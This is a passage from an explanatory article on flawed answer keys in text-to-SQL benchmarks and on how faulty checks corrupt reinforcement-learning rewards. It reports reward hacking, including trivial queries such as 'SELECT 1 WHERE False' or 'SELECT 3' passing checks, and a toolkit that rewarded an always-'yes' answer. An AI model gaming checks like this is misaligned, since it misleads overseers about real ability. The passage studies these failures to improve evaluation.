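The published figure is weak evidence of how often the writers were right. If 37% of the test items are faulty, as in the revised development set, then the writers matched the gold answer on at least four fifths of the faulty items (30% of all items), because they failed to match only 7% of all items. Some of those matching answers were still right, because a fault in a query or a question need not change the result. The writers' true accuracy could therefore be anywhere between 56% and 100%. It would be 100% if all their answers were right, including the ones that didn't match, and 56% if every match on a faulty item was wrong and every mismatch was a mistake on a sound item.

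A comparison of models with people would need participants who did not help write the gold queries, and an answer key that auditors had corrected. It should also specify whether participants get the external-knowledge notes, since BIRD's writers matched far fewer gold queries without them.

Zhu and colleagues use 92.96% as a "human proxy" on Arcwise-Plat-SQL, the corrected version of BIRD Mini-Dev. Their trained model exceeded that score, while frontier models scored in the mid-80s. But the human score comes from different items with uncorrected answers. On the corrected set, BIRD's writers would have lost marks wherever they had shared the annotators' mistakes, and gained marks wherever they had been right and the old gold query wrong. We don't know which effect would be larger, so exceeding 92.96% on the corrected set doesn't establish that a model is better than people.

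### How a system can reach 90% on Spider 2.0-Snow

The top entry scored 90.31% on 547 tasks, which is 494 successes and 53 failures. Jin and colleagues found faults in 76 of the 121 tasks whose gold queries are public. Even if all 53 failures were among those 76, the top entry would have matched the gold answer on the other 23. If the remaining 426 tasks are faulty at the same rate, it matched the gold answer on at least 290 faulty tasks in total.

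Part of the explanation is that the answer key changed after the audit. XLANG Lab, which runs Spider 2.0, repaired the evaluation suite in October 2025, and this may have raised scores substantially. *ProSPy* (2026) lists the ReFoRCE method, running on OpenAI's o3, at 36.56% on Spider 2.0-Lite. The May 2026 leaderboard lists the same combination at 62.89% on Snow. Lite has largely the same questions as Snow but spreads them over three database systems. That difference is unlikely to account for 26 points, because ProSPy's own method scored 60.15% on one and 60.51% on the other. Most of the gap probably comes from the repair, unless ReFoRCE's developers also improved the method.

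The answer key also came to accept more answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* that each task originally had a single gold query. As more teams submitted results, the maintainers found that many tasks have several valid queries that return different results, and they kept updating the suite to accept them. This fixes the scoring when a question is unclear and the gold query fits only one reading. But if the gold query is wrong, adding a correct answer beside it still lets systems pass with the wrong one.

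The audited tasks may also differ from the rest. The makers have not said that they chose the 121 public gold queries at random, and the remaining tasks could have fewer faults. Developers can also study those 121 queries, so their systems may do better on the tasks where auditors found the faults. Separate scores for tasks with and without public gold queries would show whether this happens.

Finally, a system can learn quirks in the benchmark's answers. In seven of the faulty tasks, the released answer deletes quotation marks although the task doesn't ask for it. A developer who compares a failed output with the released answer will easily spot the difference and can add an instruction that makes the system's output match in all seven. In four other tasks, the gold query converts the end date of a period to midnight at the start of that day and so drops almost all of the last day's data.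 A system that makes the same mistake may have learned it from the gold query, but the mistake is also easy to make independently. Deleting quotation marks when the task doesn't ask for it would be much stronger evidence that a system was fitted to the benchmark.

An outsider can't check whether the top systems were fitted to the answer key, because the leaderboard cites no paper for any of its twelve highest entries. The best entry with a paper, DSR-SQL, scored 63.80%, and ProSPy scored 60.51% with Claude Opus 4.5. The lead of the unpublished systems could come from better engineering, stronger models, more attempts per task or closer fitting to the key.

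There is good evidence that much of the progress since 2024 is real. For *Spider 2.0-AIFunc*, Liu and colleagues had an agent rewrite 513 of the Snow tasks so that each query must call one of Snowflake's AI functions, such as to classify reviews by complaint. The agent also revised the questions to say exactly what the query does. The 465 tasks that passed repeated checks have new gold queries, so a system can't pass by reproducing the old answers. Using only a few basic tools, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 70.3% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 67.1%. These models can write long queries over large company schemas when the question is precise.

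The same experiment suggests that some of the engineering behind high scores does not carry over. None of the three frameworks designed for ordinary text-to-SQL did better than the basic agent when given the same model and documentation.

A score on Snow means little unless the reader knows which version of the answer key was used. Emergence AI recommends that benchmark makers number their versions, use fixed snapshots of the data, and record the database engine and date of each evaluation. With that information, a reader could tell how much of the rise from 24% to 90% came from better systems and how much came from changes to the answer key.

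## Using the check as a training reward

A team can fit a system to an answer key by hand, reading its failures and adjusting the prompt. Reinforcement learning automates this. A model produces outputs, a program gives each one a number called a reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. If the reward comes from a benchmark's comparator, the model learns from every mark, including the mistaken ones. A false positive during training therefore makes the model more likely to write the same wrong query again, whereas in a test it only adds one undeserved point to the score.

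### Seq2SQL's reward in 2017

The paper that introduced WikiSQL already trained a network this way. Zhong, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *Seq2SQL*, started from a problem with ordinary training, which shows the network a gold query and raises the probability of each word in turn. Like string match, this treats a harmless change in the order of the `WHERE` conditions as a mistake. For the `WHERE` part, the researchers therefore let the network write its own conditions, ran the resulting query and set the reward by the outcome:

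| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| The query is not valid SQL | −2 |
| It runs but returns the wrong result | −1 |
| It runs and returns the right result | +1 |

They kept ordinary training for the rest of the query, where order does not matter. They also trained the conditions that way first, so the network did not start from random guesses. Reinforcement learning then raised execution accuracy on the test set from 57.1% to 59.4%. According to *A Survey on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Data Processing and Analytics* (2021), later work found that reinforcement learning added little to such systems.

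Zhong, Xiong and Socher knew that a query can return the right number by counting the wrong column, so they reported logical-form accuracy as well as execution accuracy. But they based the training reward only on the result of running the query.

### How a false positive trains a wrong query

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) applies the same idea to large language models. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, trace the term to the Tülu 3 training recipe and the method's popularity to the model DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of G answers, the check gives answer i a reward rᵢ, and GRPO computes the answer's advantage:

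Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. An answer only has to beat the rest of its group.

In a hypothetical example, a model is equally likely to write each of a group of four queries for the question "How many drivers scored more than 10 points?" Query (a) is correct, (b) lacks `DISTINCT`, (c) counts every row in `results`, and (d) adds up the high scores. One training step multiplies each query's probability by e^(0.1·A), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%.

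| Query | Reward, Monaco only | Advantage | New probability | Reward, Monaco and Imola | Advantage | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) correct | 1 | +1.00 | 27.5% | 1 | +1.73 | 29.6% |
| (b) no `DISTINCT` | 1 | +1.00 | 27.5% | 0 | −0.58 | 23.5% |
| counts all rows | 0 | −1.00 | 22.5% | 0 | −0.58 | 23.5% |
| adds up scores | 0 | −1.00 | 22.5% | 0 | −0.58 | 23.5% |

With only Monaco in the database, (b) rises from 25% to 27.5%, exactly as much as the correct query. With both races, it falls.

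The effect is stronger on questions the model rarely answers correctly. If (b) were the only one of four queries to match, its advantage would be 1.73 instead of 1. A wrong gold query does the most damage. If the annotator had written (b) as the gold query and the table contained both races, (b) would get an advantage of +1.73 and the correct query −0.58. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

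Developers of text-to-SQL models have tried several rewards. *Reward Blindness* (2026) lists two models, Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 and SQL-R1, that get 1 for an execution match and 0 otherwise. Reasoning-SQL adds partial credit for choosing the right tables and columns, for overlap with the gold query's text, for valid syntax and for a language model's approval. *ReEx-SQL* (2025) includes exact match as one of five components, so a correct query loses some reward if it is written differently from the annotator's. Partial credit gives a model something to learn from before its first match, but it also rewards incorrect queries. Rai, Singh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable*, found that partial-credit rewards gave a set of deliberately buggy queries about 0.65 on average, compared with 0.30 for a plain match.

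### Training on BIRD's errors

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) measured how annotation errors affect a model trained on them. They drew 600 items at random from BIRD's training set. One researcher corrected each item and a second checked the correction, and the two repeated this until the item passed. They changed 372 items, or 62%.

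They then trained five open-weight models, with between 32 billion and 685 billion parameters, on the original items and again on the corrected ones. On Arcwise's corrected version of BIRD Mini-Dev, the models scored 5.7 to 12.1 percentage points higher when trained on the corrected items than on the originals. The corrected training file was slightly smaller, at 588 items, so extra data cannot explain the difference. The models are also unlikely to have just learned the correctors' habits, because a separate company had corrected the test.

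Zhu and Kang also tried an algorithm that adjusts training for a known error rate. They set the rate to 62% of items, but the algorithm gave no consistent improvement. It assumes that errors occur at random, whereas annotation errors depend on the question.

### Studies that found RLVR robust

These results seem to contradict several experiments in mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answers that were supposed to be all wrong, and its accuracy on the benchmark MATH-500 still rose by up to 24 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct answers. Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. Gupta and Joshi report that the accuracy of Lv and colleagues' model on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to 72%, close to the 76% it reached with clean rewards.

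Zhu and Kang examined 20 of the answers labelled wrong in *Spurious Rewards* and found that eight were correct. Some problems had more than one right answer, and in other cases the checker had rejected an equivalent form of the right answer. A fuller check removed 16.4% of the dataset. The model trained on the rest scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained on correct answers, and about the same as when rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

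"Destructive" is a strong word for this loss. Training on the wrong answers improved the model's first attempts, although it solved fewer problems than before training when given several attempts. Some of the original gain may also come from memorization. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained the same model on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have seen, and only correct rewards gave steady improvement.

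Their objection to Lv and colleagues is that random reversals are unlike the errors of a real check. The arithmetic supports them. If 40% of rewards are reversed, right answers earn the reward 60% of the time and wrong ones 40% of the time, so the average still points in the right direction. In general, if the check accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of right ones, random errors multiply the learning signal by

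J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

Here J is 0.2, so the model learns more slowly but still learns the right thing. At 50% reversals J is zero, and Lv and colleagues' model did stop learning. An annotation error, by contrast, rewards the same wrong query every time it appears. If many items share the error, as with a missing `DISTINCT`, the model can learn it as a rule.

Fixed errors are not always so harmful, though. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's own most common wrong ones. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers replaced. Once 50% were replaced, however, Qwen got worse on graph problems, and a Llama model got worse in mathematics and science. For text-to-SQL, the direct comparison on BIRD is better evidence than the mathematics experiments because it uses errors that annotators actually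 made.

### ReViSQL's corrected training set

In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL*, Zhu, Jin, Choi and Kang took the correction further with ReViSQL, a training method, and BIRD-Platinum, a set of about 2,500 items sampled at random from BIRD's training set and corrected. For each item, an AI reviewer wrote a report, an expert examined the item before reading the report, and a second expert checked the result. The order mattered because the AI reviewer found only 24.5% of the errors, although 90.6% of the errors it flagged were real.

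The experts found at least one error in 61.1% of the items. They corrected 52.1% of the gold queries, 26.2% of the questions and 18.2% of the external-knowledge notes, and dropped 1.5% of the items because they could not be answered from the database. Each corrected query had to return a different result from the original, so the query errors changed the gold answer, unlike some of the faults that auditors found in BIRD's development set.

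One question asked how many male users had a tweet with over 1,000 likes. The gold query set the threshold at 10 likes instead and lacked `DISTINCT`, so it counted a man once for every tweet above that threshold. A model trained on uncorrected items used `DISTINCT` correctly in only 5 of the 30 problems that needed it.

The experts also changed questions whose gold result was empty, although BIRD was meant to exclude them. `SELECT 1 WHERE False` earns the full reward on every such question. A few of these questions inflate a test score only slightly, but a model in training could discover that the same useless query works on all of them.

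The main experiment used Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The table shows its accuracy on the two corrected versions of BIRD Mini-Dev when it generates one query per question. The first three rows are calculated from the differences that the ReViSQL team reports.

| Training | Only gold queries corrected | Questions and notes corrected too |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 81% | about 85% |
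| BIRD's original training set, shaped reward | about 74% | about 80% |
| BIRD-Platinum, plain reward | about 89% | about 90% |
| BIRD-Platinum, shaped reward | 91.4% | 93.8% |

The model performed worse after training on the original items than it did without that training, even though there were almost four times as many original items.

### Two faults that correct data leave

Even when the gold query is correct, a wrong query can return the same result by coincidence. In a trial run of 300 training steps, ReViSQL compared rewarded queries with the gold queries using VeriEQL, which searches for a small database on which two queries give different results. On average, VeriEQL found such a database for 32.8% of the rewarded queries. The share stayed between 28.8% and 38.4% and did not fall as the model improved.

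This figure could be too high or too low. The search allowed only two rows per table, so it would miss a difference that appears only with three or more. It also treated every column as either a whole number or text and enforced only the rules declared in the schema, so some of its counterexamples may be databases that could never exist. A refuted query may also be correct if the gold query is still wrong.

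Rai and colleagues tested a more direct check. It runs each query on the original database and on two hidden copies with changed or added rows, and pays only if all the results match the gold query's. They tried it on synthetic questions about a retail business:

| Queries paid in full | One database | With hidden copies |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic buggy queries | 29.5% | 16.8% |
| Deliberate cheats, such as `SELECT 3` | 54.1% | 1.9% |

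The check rejected none of 2,847 correct queries. But a small model trained with a milder version of the check-based reward answered 8.4% of new questions correctly, compared with 11.7% with the ordinary reward. The difference ranged from −7.2 to +1.2 points over three training runs, so it may be due to chance. The two rewards disagreed on only 5–7% of the model's queries, so the better check added little training signal.

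The other fault was that models ignored the notes. One of BIRD's notes defines "sodium-free" as zero sodium, but the model counted anything below 5 as sodium-free, presumably because it had learned a similar definition elsewhere. This kind of mistake explained 8 of the 33 failures that ReViSQL examined. A reward based on the query's result cannot prevent it, because a query that ignores the note still gets the full reward when no recipe in the data has a sodium value above zero but below 5.

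### The shaped reward

The ReViSQL team therefore changed the reward to

R = ρ − 0.1 · (number of broken rules),

where

- ρ = 0 if the results differ,
- ρ = 1 if they match and VeriEQL finds no counterexample, runs out of time or cannot handle the query,
- ρ = 0.8 if they match but VeriEQL finds a counterexample.

Under the two rules, the model must turn each note into a requirement for the query by its second turn, then go back through the notes and verify each one when it submits the query. A query that matches but that VeriEQL refutes, from a model that skipped the verification, earns 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7. An answer in the wrong format earns −1. The rules are checked with a simple text search, which can detect whether the model wrote a verification but not whether the verification is sound. Even so, only 1 of 23 failures in a later trial came from ignoring a note.

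The discount for a refuted query is small, and its effect depends on the rest of the group. If (a) earns 1, (b) earns 0.8 and the other two earn 0, the advantages are 1.21, 0.77, −0.99 and −0.99, so training still makes (b) more likely. If (b) is the only match, its advantage is 1.73, the same as without the discount, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. The discount makes refuted queries less likely only when nearly every query in the group matches. A harsher penalty would discourage false positives more, but it would also punish more correct queries when VeriEQL is mistaken.

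The shaped reward added 2.8 and 3.8 points in the table above, or about 14 and 19 of the 498 items. The comparison does not separate the effect of the discount from that of the rules about notes. Given how much results varied between runs in Rai and colleagues' experiment, confirming a gain of this size would take repeated training runs. Correcting the data added several times more, and it also improved Zhu and Kang's five models.

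### 93.0% and the human figure

The trained model performs best when it writes 16 queries for each question. A program then groups the queries by result and picks one at random from the largest group. On the version of Mini-Dev with only the gold queries corrected, this raised accuracy from 91.4% to 93.0% (95% confidence interval 90.4% to 94.9%). Zhu and colleagues put the cost at $0.56 per question, 12–15% of what the frontier models in their comparison cost.

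The model's score of 93.0% is higher than BIRD's human figure of 92.96% by less than one question, and the human figure comes from different items with an uncorrected answer key. The model's score is also an execution match on BIRD's own data, so it can include the same kind of coincidental matches that the shaped reward is meant to discourage.

Another concern is that the same four researchers corrected both the training set and the test set, building on Arcwise's work for the test set. Correctors have to settle questions that have no single right answer, such as whether to return every tied row. A model trained on their decisions has an advantage on a test that follows the same decisions, and the older systems in the comparison did not have that advantage.

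Another model, Qwen3-235B, scored 11.8 points higher on Spider 2.0's SQLite tasks and 14.0 points higher on Snow after training on BIRD-Platinum than after training on BIRD's original items. Other people wrote Spider 2.0's gold answers, so shared habits seem to be only part of the explanation. The model still solved only 37% of the SQLite tasks, so human-level accuracy on BIRD, even if real, would not extend to harder databases.

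### Lessons for other automatic rewards

Because the advantage formula is not specific to SQL, any check that rewards a wrong answer makes that answer more likely, whether it is a query, a program or a proof. The amount of harm depends on whether the model can reliably produce the error. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the check for arithmetic problems accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. SQL rewards can have similar flaws. Rai and colleagues found that on yes-or-no questions whose true answer was yes, a public training toolkit, AgentTune, gave full reward to a model that always answered "yes" and padded its query with `WHERE 1 = 1`. The maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

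False positives that a model cannot exploit may do little damage. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models to write Python, using either a benchmark's few original tests or a much larger set. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, and nearly half of the false positives were real bugs, but accuracy on new problems differed by only 0.20 points between the two training setups. The models already tended to write these wrong programs, and did not write them more often over 400 steps. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task and noted which passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. This predicted well where the false positives would occur, and a developer can do the same for any reward that has a stricter check available.

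Checking a random sample of the answer key by hand is also worthwhile for any reward, and so is removing items that a trivial answer satisfies. A reward for the final result can't show whether the model used the information it was given. Similarly, in mathematics, a correct answer with faulty reasoning can earn full marks.

Other lessons apply only to SQL. Missing `DISTINCT`s, ties and `NULL`s cause many of the errors in checking it, and the remedies do not transfer to other tasks. Checkers for mathematics also err differently, mostly by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. Comparing query results avoids much of this problem but accepts more wrong answers.

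SQL also makes false positives unusually quick to find. A program can change the rows and run the gold query again to get a new correct answer. Rai and colleagues did this in about a millisecond of processor time per query. Tests of Python code can do something similar with a reference solution, but the method doesn't work for a mathematics problem with only one stored answer.
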